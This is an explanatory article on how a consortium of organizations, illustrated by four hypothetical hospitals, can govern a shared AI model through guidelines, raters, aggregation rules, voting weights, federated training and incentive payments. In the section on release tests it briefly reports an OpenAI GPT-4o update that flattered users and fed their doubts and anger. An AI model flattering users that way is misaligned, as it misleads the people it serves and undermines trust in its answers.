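# How groups of organizations can govern an AI model they share

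## What a consortium has to decide about a shared model

Most AI models have one owner, a company that trains the model, decides how it should behave and answers for what it does. A smaller number belong to several organizations, such as hospitals, banks, drug companies or public bodies, that pool data, computing power or staff because none of them has enough alone. The agreement they sign makes them a consortium, a group of organizations that build or run something together, and gives each member rights and duties toward the others. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why such a group would want to govern its model jointly. Members that shared the cost will want a share of whatever the model earns, and they may also want different things from the model. Ordinary contracts can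 deal with the money, but disagreements about the model are harder to resolve because the members have to share one model.

In a hypothetical case, four hospitals, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dale, train a model that answers patients' questions about their symptoms, and they put it on their websites. They cannot agree on when it should tell a patient to go to an emergency department. Ash is a city teaching hospital whose emergency department is full most nights, so its doctors want the model to send people there only when they have clear warning signs. Birch runs same-day clinics and wants the model to send doubtful cases to them. Many of Cedar's patients have no regular doctor, so the emergency department is the only place they can go. Dale is a small rural hospital an hour's drive from the nearest emergency department, and its doctors want the warning to come early because patients who wait for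 clear signs still have to make the drive.

Each hospital has a point, since models both underrate and overrate urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 clinician-written cases under varying conditions and found that it underrated 52 percent of the emergencies. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on reconstructed patient conversations and found that models with few errors of one kind tended to make many of the other. GPT-5.5, given a short instruction to be safe and brief, missed only 9.8 percent of the urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 56.9 percent of the cases that did not call for it, or not yet. Gemini Pro, with the same instruction, made that second mistake in 14.6 percent of cases but failed to recommend professional care in 63.7 percent of the cases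 that needed it. A better model would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but as long as some doubt remains, somebody has to choose which mistake to prefer. Hua and colleagues also point out that the right advice may depend on local access to care, same-day appointments and nurse phone lines, so Ash and Dale could both be right about their own patients.

### Six places to settle the dispute

The hospitals can set the model's behaviour at six points: the written guidelines, the choice of raters, the formula that combines the ratings, the test before release, the standing instructions, and the later updates. Few consortia have documented how they handle any of these. Much of the evidence therefore comes by analogy from laboratory experiments and from companies that own their models outright.

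The hospitals would probably start with a written norm, meaning a rule about what the model should do, refuse or prefer. All four would quickly agree to "Recommend emergency care when symptoms suggest a serious condition", but each would interpret it differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, examined OpenAI's published specification, which is far more detailed than anything most consortia are likely to write. They generated hundreds of thousands of requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values, then asked three AI models to judge whether answers to a sample of them complied with the specification. Any two judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time, and much of their disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), human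 annotators often went against the principles even when the principles all supported the same choice. The hospitals therefore also need an interpreter for the norms they write.

Second, a consortium has to decide who rates the model's answers, which matters because developers use those ratings to train the model. Türkoğlu explains in *Large Language Models* (2026) that a model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, which makes it fluent but not necessarily helpful or safe. In training from feedback, people then rank several answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Newer methods skip the reward model and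 train the main model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Hospitals that could never build a large model from scratch can still afford to change how one behaves, because the work can be done with few raters and modest computing. Türkoğlu reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, used about 40 raters, mostly English-speaking. For the largest version, this training took less than 2 percent of the computing used for the original text training, not counting the cost of collecting the rankings.

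The consortium also has to decide who supplies the ratings. If Ash supplies the emergency physicians, the model learns Ash's threshold. Even trained physicians disagree with one another. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set the correct answers for a triage test by majority vote among three physicians, and physicians matched that majority 90.5 percent of the time. On about one judgment in ten, a different panel might have produced a different "correct" answer. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested directly how raters affect a trained model. The study used ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to train separate copies of several small models, each on a different group's ratings. Copies trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than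 those trained on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points, and copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. These differences are modest and come from questions about gender rather than medicine, but they held across seven models.

The third decision is the aggregation rule, the formula that combines members' feedback into one training signal. Suppose the raters from Ash, Birch and Cedar would let a patient wait until morning and Dale's rater would not. A majority vote would discard Dale's answer, while an average would still give it some weight. This choice can substantially affect the model's behavior. When Ali and colleagues kept every rating, the reduction in their models' toxicity was about 50% larger than under majority voting, a bigger difference than any they found between groups of raters.

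Hospitals also face a legal and practical obstacle: they often cannot send patient records to one another. Federated learning is a way around it, and Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *The governance of federated learning*, describe the usual procedure. A central server sends every member a copy of the current model. Each member trains its copy on its own records, which stay where they are, and sends back only the changed parameters. The server combines these into a new shared model, usually by a plain or weighted average, and sends it out again. The rounds continue until the model performs well enough or the budget runs out. If the hospitals set the weights by their share of the patient records, say 40, 35, 20 and 5 percent, then each parameter in the new model is

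new value = 0.40 × Ash + 0.35 × Birch + 0.20 × Cedar + 0.05 × Dale

where each name stands for the value that hospital sent back. Here too the members have two things to decide. The system in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) checks before each round which sites have permission to take part, and only then applies the combining formula. A hospital can lose its influence through the formula, or it can lose it at the door.

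The fourth decision is what test a model must pass before release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and fed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had looked good and early users had liked the update, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company relied on the positive results and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call." It also found that several changes, each harmless when tested alone, had probably caused the problem together, among them a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The hospitals could face the same choice if a candidate model passes its automated tests and Ash is content, but two doctors at Dale who have spent a day with it are uneasy. The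 agreement has to say whether their unease stops the release. Otherwise, whoever is in charge of the release will decide.

After release, the hospitals can still steer the model through system instructions, a text that the operator places ahead of every conversation and the patient normally never sees. These instructions are the easiest way to change the model's behaviour and perhaps the easiest to overlook. The short instruction that Hua and colleagues added to their tests shifted the threshold for recommending care in opposite directions in different models. With it, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended unnecessary care less often (35.0 percent of the relevant cases, down from 61.8) and missed needed care more often (17.8 percent, up from 6.2). Mistral Large 3 missed needed care far less often (7.5 percent, down from 47.3) and recommended unnecessary care far more often (43.1 percent, up from 16.3).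 Even the person writing an instruction may therefore not know which side of the dispute it will favour. Weeks of testing can also miss an instruction's effects. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a limit on answer length to its coding assistant's instructions in April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then revealed a 3 percent drop on one measure of quality, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after shipping it. It now runs a wide set of tests on every change to those instructions.

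Finally, the consortium has to decide how to handle later updates, such as when medical guidance changes, a fifth hospital joins, or Dale leaves and wants its contribution removed from the model. *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, advises members to settle in their agreement how a member can withdraw and what then happens to its data and its influence. It also advises them to decide, before the model goes into use, who is responsible for retraining it and for rolling it back to an earlier version. Deciding this in advance lets members act quickly. OpenAI changed its system instructions late on a Sunday night and began a full rollback on the Monday. Four hospital boards that need three weeks to schedule a meeting could not do that, so somebody must have the authority to act first and report afterwards.

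A hospital that wins at one of these points can lose at the next. Dale might get its early warning into the guidelines, but raters from Ash could then train the model not to give it. Ash might lose on the guidelines, the raters and the release vote and still get its way by adding one line to the system instructions, if its own staff maintain them.

### Four questions for any consortium

Underneath the six points lie four questions, which apply equally to a hospital model, a scoring formula or a satellite network.

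The members need a text or procedure that sets shared norms for what the model should do, and a person or body that interprets those norms in cases nobody foresaw.

A consortium has to decide how much weight to give each member. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) lists the usual grounds for giving one member more votes than another: the volume of data it brings, the computing power it provides and the quality of its past participation. All three reward contribution, but a consortium could just as well count the people affected. Dale brings little, although its patients may have the most to lose from a late warning. Members also have to decide whether to use the same shares for votes and for training, which they are not required to do.

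A consortium has to settle who can block a decision. A veto lets one member or body do so alone. Some agreements grant vetoes explicitly. Others require double approval, which means that two separate bodies, such as a medical board and a members' assembly, must both agree, so either can block a decision. A veto can also be built into the software. Bluemke and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that make a sensitive model available only after several parties have approved the use. Voting rules can also create a veto by accident.

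A consortium has to decide who is accountable for monitoring the model's performance, explaining and repairing its failures, and compensating anyone harmed. The law may assign some of these duties regardless of what the members agree. For the rest, Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The eight features she found in long-lived arrangements include monitors who answer to the members, penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence, and quick, cheap ways to resolve conflicts. Garrido-Merchán argues that shared AI models resemble those resources closely enough for the same features to matter. That is plausible for a consortium of four hospitals that meet every month, though shared models have been tested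 for only a few years, compared with decades or centuries for the arrangements Ostrom studied.

### Why votes and power differ

Suppose the hospitals vote on the emergency threshold, using their shares of the patient records as voting weights: 40 for Ash, 35 for Birch, 20 for Cedar and 5 for Dale. They still have to choose a quota, the share of the votes a proposal needs to pass, and the quota matters as much as the weights.

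A winning coalition is a group of members whose combined votes reach the quota. A member is decisive if the coalition would fall short without it. The table lists every coalition that wins at a quota of 51 and shows what happens to it at 67.

| Coalition | Votes | Decisive members at a quota of 51 | Decisive members at a quota of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, Birch | 75 | Ash, Birch | Ash, Birch |
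| Ash, Cedar | 60 | Ash, Cedar | (loses) |
| Birch, Cedar | 55 | Birch, Cedar | (loses) |
| Ash, Birch, Cedar | 95 | none | Ash, Birch |
| Ash, Birch, Dale | 80 | Ash, Birch | Ash, Birch |
| Ash, Cedar, Dale | 65 | Ash, Cedar | (loses) |
| Birch, Cedar, Dale | 60 | Birch, Cedar | (loses) |
| All four | 100 | none | Ash, Birch |

The Banzhaf index, which takes its name from the American lawyer John Banzhaf, turns such a list into a measure of voting power. Count the coalitions in which a member is decisive, then divide by the total of those counts for all members:

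power of a member = (coalitions in which it is decisive) ÷ (sum of these counts over all members)

At a quota of 51, Ash, Birch and Cedar are each decisive four times, for a total of 12, so each has a third of the power. Cedar has half of Ash's votes but the same power, because any two of the three large members can pass a proposal and no single one can. Dale is never decisive, so its 5 votes never change a result.

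With a quota of 67, the only winning coalitions are the four that contain both Ash and Birch. Each of the two is decisive in all four, so each has half the power, and Cedar's share falls from a third to zero. Ash and Birch now each hold a veto, although nobody wrote one into the agreement. A member can block alone if its weight is greater than 100 minus the quota, which is 33 here. Raising the quota weakens Cedar here, although people often raise quotas to protect smaller members.

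Small changes to the quota can also have odd effects. At a quota of 65, Ash, Cedar and Dale together have just enough votes to pass a proposal, so all three are needed. Ash is then decisive in five coalitions, Birch in three, Cedar in one and Dale in one, which gives them 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent of the power. Dale has as much power as Cedar, despite having a quarter of Cedar's votes. If the quota were two points higher, neither would have any power.

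The index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, so it reflects the voting rules but not the members' preferences. Cedar and Dale both want earlier warnings and would usually vote together, so at a quota of 51 they would need one ally, most likely Birch. A veto is also most valuable to a member that prefers the status quo. If the model starts with a high threshold for emergency care and the quota is 67, Ash can keep it there indefinitely by voting no. The members would do well to debate the starting position before the voting rules.

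Dale's 5 percent has no effect in a vote that requires 51 or 67 percent, but through the weighted average, it slightly changes every parameter in each round of federated training. A small member might reasonably care more about the aggregation rule than about its vote.

### Who runs the server

Someone has to carry out what the members decide. In federated learning, this is the orchestrator, the party that runs the server combining members' updates. According to Barbereau and colleagues, the orchestrator also schedules the updates, looks after security and can affect the accuracy and bias of the result. They sort the possible arrangements into types of organization based on three choices: whether the participants collaborate or compete over data, whether training runs through a central server or directly between the members, and whether one party or all of them will own the finished model.

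| Type | Who controls the orchestrator | Example or likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The members, who stay independent and share decisions and ownership | Three medical research networks |
| In-house | One company, which also owns the model | Google's phone keyboard |
| Joint venture | A new company that the members own together, usually for profit | None yet identified |
| Third party | An outside body with no stake in the result | A financial regulator or central bank, proposed for banks |
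| Decentralised autonomous organisation | Rules in software, with no ordinary management | Speculative |

Under an in-house arrangement, one of the four hospitals, say Ash, would run the server and own the model, while the others would help train it and accept the result. A joint venture would put a company between the hospitals and the model, and its managers would need to earn money. A third party, perhaps a university or a health authority, would remove the suspicion that Ash is favouring itself, but whoever ran the server might know little about Dale's patients. In a consortium, the members keep control and have to settle all four questions themselves.

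Barbereau and colleagues built the framework from a workshop and conversations with 15 experts from health, finance and energy, then checked it against the four mature applications they could find. Three were medical consortia and the fourth was the Google keyboard, so the remaining types are forecasts. The boundaries between types are also loose. The researchers class a brain-tumour project with 71 sites on six continents as a consortium, yet cite it when discussing a single trusted party that acts for everyone. Another of the medical consortia trains through a central server, so a reader can't tell from the label whose staff have the passwords. By their own account, the researchers cover coordination among members but not how members define the problem the model should solve. The framework therefore doesn't cover how to set the emergency threshold.

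Their most useful observation for the hospitals may be that whoever starts a collaboration typically controls it, because the initiator largely decides how the governance will work before the others arrive. Latecomers are also at a disadvantage because each new participant improves the model less than the one before, until accuracy stops rising, and early members may argue that later ones deserve less. If Ash recruited the other three, hosted the server and wrote the first draft of the agreement, it probably also proposed basing votes on patient records, and Dale's best chance to object was before it signed.

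## Experiments on combining members' feedback in training

A hospital can let its doctors' ratings shape a shared model without showing those ratings to anyone else. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested one way of doing this. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training from people's rankings described earlier.) The members first train a small model together that predicts which answers a group will prefer, based on a few examples of that group's past choices. Each round of training then has four steps:

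1. The server has the current shared model answer a batch of questions, and it sends the questions and answers to every member.
2. Each member scores the answers on its own computers, using the predictor and its private examples, and returns only the scores.
3. The server uses the aggregation rule to combine the scores for each answer into one number.
4. The server trains the shared model on the combined scores, and the next round begins.

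Members need less computing power for this than for the federated training described earlier, in which each hospital trained its own copy of the model. However, *Federated Agent Optimization*, a 2026 survey of the field, points out that a preference label can reveal how an individual case ended, which matters if hospitals score answers about real patients.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose three hospitals hold weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they score two answers to a patient with an unclear but worrying symptom. Answer A tells the patient to wait until morning. The large hospital gives it 0.9, the middle-sized one 0.2 and the small one 0.1. Answer B tells the patient to phone a nurse now, and it gets 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The weighted averages are:

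A = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.61

B = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.56

The minimum takes the lowest score that any member gave, and the maximum takes the highest.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.61 | 0.56 | A |
| Equal average | 0.40 | 0.53 | B |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |

The rules reflect different views of fairness. Under an average, a large gain for one member can make up for losses to the others. With equal weights, this matches the utilitarian view that everyone's benefit counts the same. The minimum reflects the egalitarian view that an answer is only as good as it is for the member it serves worst. The maximum is the score from whichever member likes the answer most. Few members would call that fair, but it is a useful comparison in experiments.

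Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, put the equal average, the minimum and the maximum on a single scale. For n members with scores r₁ to rₙ, their formula is

combined score = (1/α) × log[(exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αrₙ)) ÷ n]

where the designers choose α. At zero, the formula becomes the equal average. It approaches the minimum as α falls and the maximum as α rises. Answer A scores 0.22 when α is −5, 0.40 when it is 0 and 0.69 when it is 5. Answer B stays between 0.53 and 0.54 throughout, because the hospitals nearly agree about it. In choosing α, a consortium would be deciding how much disagreement should count against an answer.

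Srewa and colleagues' own proposal lets the emphasis change during training. Their adaptive rule keeps a running record, h, of how well the model has satisfied each member, and it gives more weight to members with a low record:

weight of member i = exp((1 − hᵢ) ÷ 0.1) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all members)

If the three hospitals had records of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their weights would be 9, 24 and 67 percent. The server then computes log[(exp(a₁r₁) + … + exp(aₙrₙ)) ÷ n], where a₁ to aₙ are these weights. With weights this small, the result ranks answers much as a weighted average would. When the members' scores are nearly equal, the server uses a plain average instead. The method treats fairness as compensation, giving members that the model has served badly more say in what it learns next. It does not use the weights that the hospitals negotiated, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

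### What the experiments found

In their 2025 evaluation, Srewa and colleagues treated countries as the members. They took 2,554 multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as politics, religion and technology, from the Pew Research Center's global attitudes surveys. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to estimate how strongly a typical group would favour each option and, as a separate task, to rank the options from most to least popular. Each country's score depended on how closely the model's output matched that country's predicted opinions.

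The researchers reported the average score across countries, the score of the worst-served country and a fairness index:

fairness index = average over all questions of 1 ÷ (1 + (standard deviation of the scores ÷ their mean)²)

An index of 1 means every country got the same score, which may be low. In runs that rewarded only perfectly ordered lists, the index for that measure reached 1.00 even though the model ordered fewer than a third of the lists correctly.

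The choice of rule made little difference on the estimation task. In one set of runs, the model's average distance from the countries' opinions was 0.05 under all four rules, where 0 is a perfect match, and its distance from the worst-served country's opinions was 0.06. The rules differed more on the ranking task. With a training score that gave credit for each option in the correct place, the adaptive rule reached an average of 0.61 and a fairness index of 0.95, against 0.58 and 0.92 for the plain average. But the worst-served country did slightly better under the plain average, at 0.47 against 0.45. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's result for the worst-served country, but its results table shows that this figure is the rule's average across countries.

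With a different training score, the maximum did best on the same measure for both the average and the worst-served country. This is surprising because the maximum ignores whoever is unhappy. The countries may not have disagreed enough for the choice of rule to matter much, and Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that these surveys may make agreement unusually easy.

A follow-up paper, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), added a set of US survey questions whose groups include Protestants, Republicans, men and people earning over $100,000. It also added two models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, and dropped the maximum. It raised the fairness index at which the adaptive rule falls back on the plain average from 0.9 to 0.99. The table gives the results for the ranking task, with the average score first and the worst-served group's score second.

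| Groups and model | Minimum | Equal average | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
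| US groups, Qwen | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The paper's main claim is that the adaptive rule improves the worst-served group's score by up to 28 percent over averaging. That figure comes from the first row, where the score rises from 0.359 to 0.461. The gains for the US groups were between 2 and 10 percent. The tables give no margins of error, so a gap as small as 0.309 to 0.315 may be due to chance. Taking the minimum did better than the adaptive rule for the worst-served US group with two of the three models, and plain averaging produced the highest average score with Gemma.

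On the estimation task, the adaptive rule usually scored a few hundredths higher than the other rules. For Gemma and the countries, its mean score was 0.861 and its score for the worst-served country was 0.843, compared with 0.839 and 0.812 for plain averaging. The exception was Qwen with the US groups, where the minimum rule had a mean score of 0.823 and the adaptive rule 0.780. The fairness index can exaggerate differences between rules. For Gemma and the countries, it was 0.970 under plain averaging and 0.9995 under the minimum rule, although the mean and worst scores differed by no more than 0.005.

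Surprisingly, using the minimum seldom produced the best result for the group it is supposed to protect. Srewa and colleagues argue that training with the minimum uses only one group's score at a time and discards the information in the others. If so, a consortium would have a practical reason to avoid the minimum even if its members shared the egalitarian view behind it.

None of these experiments tested a consortium. The members were survey populations, and a fixed predictor supplied their scores. The US groups overlap, since one person can be a Protestant, a man and a Republican. Each run used a single computer, and nobody negotiated, threatened to leave or had a reason to lie. The models only predicted opinions on multiple-choice questions, which is very different from advising a patient.

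Real members may also disagree more sharply than these countries did. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, trained one reward model on four equal groups of simulated users with conflicting tastes in style. The model predicted users' choices with 50.4 percent accuracy, about the same as chance. Ten further training steps on each user's own ratings raised its accuracy to 93.5 percent.

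### The voting rule inside ordinary training

Developers who train a model on people's feedback use some rule to combine it, even if they never choose one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to AI training. A standard reward model that has unlimited ratings and can give any answer any score ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. The Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over divisive ones, and critics say it rewards blandness.

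The result also depends on which alternatives are available. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B. If these are the only two answers, A wins. Then suppose the server adds C, a clumsier paraphrase of B. The 60 percent rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with both B and C, so its Borda score is 60 percent. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so its score is the average, 70 percent. B now comes first, although most raters still prefer A to B.

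Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. In a consortium, whoever runs the server can also influence the outcome by choosing which answers to send out for rating. Many developers avoid this particular reversal, perhaps without intending to, by first reducing each comparison to a majority verdict. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, so A would stay first. The choice between keeping every rating and taking a majority, which greatly affected toxicity in Ali and colleagues' experiments, is therefore also a choice between two voting rules.

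Some reward models may be unable to follow either rule faithfully. If a reward model can score answers only by a fixed set of features, its ranking may conflict with preferences shared by most or even all raters. The 2026 paper *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* studies the trade-offs of forcing such a model to match those preferences.

### When members exaggerate

All these rules assume that members report their scores honestly. In the three-hospital example, the middle-sized hospital prefers B and can make it win by reporting 0 for A and 1 for B instead of its true scores of 0.2 and 0.5. The weighted averages then become 0.55 for A and 0.71 for B. The large hospital can respond by reporting 1 for A and 0 for B. Once all three report only zeros and ones, A wins by 0.60 to 0.40. The weighted average has then become a weighted vote, in which the large hospital has all the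 voting power because it holds more than half the weight.

The minimum is even easier to exploit. If the large hospital reports 0 for B, B's minimum falls to 0 and A wins with a minimum of 0.1. The rule effectively gives every member a veto over any answer, however small the member's weight. Under the adaptive rule, a member could gain influence without misstating which answers it prefers. If it subtracted 0.1 from every score it reported, its record would eventually fall by 0.1, and its weight would grow about 2.7 times relative to the others'.

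Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat the problem formally in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, where one example is hospitals in the same city with different specialties. In their model, each group reports its size and preferences, and the trainer looks for the model that gives the groups the greatest total benefit, with more weight for larger groups, without moving too far from the original model. Sun and colleagues prove that honesty is rarely a group's best strategy if nobody has to pay. Any group that likes some answers better than others, and finds none completely worthless, can gain by understating the value of its least favourite, whatever the other groups report.

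They also tested the problem on Llama-2 7B, an older Meta model. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In another, the two groups cared about different qualities in a summary. A group could gain by overstating its size or by exaggerating how much its preferences differed from the other group's. As in Srewa and colleagues' work, the groups were simulated, with reward models representing their preferences.

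### Making exaggeration expensive

Sun and colleagues' remedy is a payment rule that adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Each member pays for the loss that its participation causes the others:

payment = (others' benefit from the model trained without this member) − (others' benefit from the model trained with it)

The full formula also accounts for how far each model moves from the original, but in the three-hospital example a member's benefit can be its weight times its true score. When everyone is honest, A wins. Without the large hospital, the other two would have chosen B, which is worth 0.20 to them, over A, which is worth 0.07. The large hospital pays the difference, 0.13. The other two pay nothing, because A would still have won if either one had been absent.

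If the middle-sized hospital now exaggerates and B wins, the others' benefit falls from 0.55 to 0.41, so it has to pay 0.14. Its own benefit rises by only 0.09, from 0.06 to 0.15, so it would have done better to tell the truth. With such payments, honesty was also the most profitable strategy in every case Sun and colleagues tested.

Hospitals or public agencies might be able to use such payments, since members already have to share the cost of training and it would not be strange to bill them different amounts. The payments may not add up to that cost, but the consortium could cover the rest with fees that don't depend on what a member reports. Computing the payments exactly takes one extra training run per member, which four hospitals could probably afford. Stopping the extra runs early would save money, but some payments might then turn negative. The rule does not work with the minimum,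 because it requires a total that can be split into members' shares.

Putting a price on the benefits would be harder. Dale would have to say what an earlier emergency warning is worth in money, and Ash would have to do the same for a less crowded emergency department. A public agency might struggle to justify paying for influence over medical advice, especially if a richer agency could more easily afford it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call payments "often impractical in real-world applications", which seems right for hospitals.

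Members could also get around the payments by coordinating their reports. If the middle-sized and small hospitals both report 0 for A and 1 for B, then B wins. The small hospital pays nothing, and the middle-sized one pays 0.08, less than the 0.09 it gains. Hospitals whose staff meet every month could easily arrange this.

### Doing without payments

Kleine Buening and colleagues look for rules that encourage honesty without payments. They find that if a rule always makes honesty the best strategy, then in the worst case it achieves no more than 1/k of the greatest possible total benefit, where k is the number of raters. For four hospitals, that limit is a quarter. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which roughly means that a rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

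Under further assumptions, they can come close to ensuring honest ratings while giving up less. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median, which one extreme report can barely move. It works better as the number of raters and ratings grows, so it suits a large pool of doctors better than a consortium of four institutions. Weighting the median by size would not help much in the three-hospital example, because the large hospital holds more than half the weight and the weighted median would always be its own score.

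*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler solution. When the model has to choose between two answers, the server can count which one each member prefers and ignore how strongly, so exaggerating achieves nothing. The paper proves that honesty is the best strategy under such a rule, provided that members' weights don't depend on what they report, which is not true of the adaptive rule.

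The server could follow the weighted majority, or it could train the model to reflect each side in proportion to its weight. With proportional training, the model in the three-hospital example would give answer A 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent. That might be a sensible compromise about tone, but in triage the model would give different advice to patients with the same symptoms.

Ignoring the strength of preferences can also reduce total benefit. In theory, the loss has no limit when a small group cares a great deal and a large majority leans slightly the other way, and Dale may be in that position. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the losses there were limited. But in the chatbot data, from 2,387 people, standard training left some of them worse off than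 if the model had picked answers at random.

A consortium could prevent this by setting a floor below which no member's benefit may fall. Mathematically, a floor gives extra weight to the members that would otherwise end up below it. In the chatbot data, raising the floor lowered the average benefit, mainly because a few people gained less from the protection than others lost. A floor also depends on how strongly each member feels, so members again have a reason to exaggerate. Before granting Dale a floor, the other hospitals might ask for evidence they can check, such as how long its patients have to drive.

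## Health record networks: Epic Cosmos and the Cancer AI Alliance

Several hundred health systems already pool data used to train shared AI models, and they elect a council to help govern the pool. Epic sells the software many hospitals use to keep patient records. Customers that opt in send Epic a copy of those records without names or other direct identifiers. Epic calls the combined records Cosmos and has used part of them to train a family of AI models that predict what will happen to a patient next. Cosmos is direct evidence of how members govern shared data, but it is much less clear whether they also govern the models.

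*The Cosmos Collaborative* (Tarabichi, Frees and colleagues, 2021) described a pool of 60 million patients' records from 75 sites. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* (Howat, Martell and colleagues, 2026) reported that the pool had grown to 300 million records from 337 organizations by April 2025. Most of the organizations are in the United States, with a few in Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia.

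Cosmos gathers hospitals' records on Epic's computers instead of using federated learning. Members' researchers can analyse the records there but cannot download them. Members must send data on nearly all their patients' visits. Tarabichi and colleagues counted this "all or none" approach among the limitations of Cosmos, along with members' lack of control over the questions that others ask of their data.

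### How Curiosity makes a prediction

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) introduced the models under the name Comet, though Epic now calls them Curiosity. The researchers trained three versions, the largest with 1 billion parameters, on 115 billion medical events from the records of 118 million patients. The models learn as language models do, but predict the next event instead of the next word. An event can be a visit, a diagnosis, a lab result, a prescription or a procedure, and special symbols mark the passing of time.

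To estimate a patient's risk, Curiosity starts from the patient's history and generates many possible futures. The risk is then a proportion:

risk of an event within a period = (futures in which it happens in that period) ÷ (futures that cover the whole period or in which it has already happened)

Suppose the model generates 60 futures for one patient. Six include a stroke within two years, 50 run for two years without one, and four stop before the two years are up. The estimated risk excludes those four, so it is 6 ÷ 56, or about 11 percent.

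Somebody still has to decide how high the risk must be before the software alerts a doctor. If a hospital thinks a missed case is k times as bad as a needless alert, an alert is worthwhile when risk × k is greater than 1 − risk, which means

risk > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Ash might consider a missed emergency four times as bad as a needless alert, and so want an alert when the risk reaches 20 percent. Dale, an hour from the nearest emergency department, might consider it 19 times as bad and want an alert at 5 percent. Both could use the same model, as long as each may set its own threshold. Disagreements among consortium members are therefore easier to accommodate in a model that predicts risks than in one that gives patients advice. Waxler and colleagues used a 10 percent threshold in one test, but only for the experiment.

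The researchers tested Curiosity on 78 tasks against models built specifically for each one. The largest version did as well or better on most of them. For predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it scored 0.770, against 0.717 for the best specialised model. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who returned above one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5. In patients treated for high cholesterol, Curiosity did worse than the specialised models at predicting every diagnosis tested, and the researchers do not know why. Epic makes a slightly stronger claim on its website, that Curiosity outperformed the specialised models in a majority of the 78 cases, while the paper's claim includes cases in which it only matched them.

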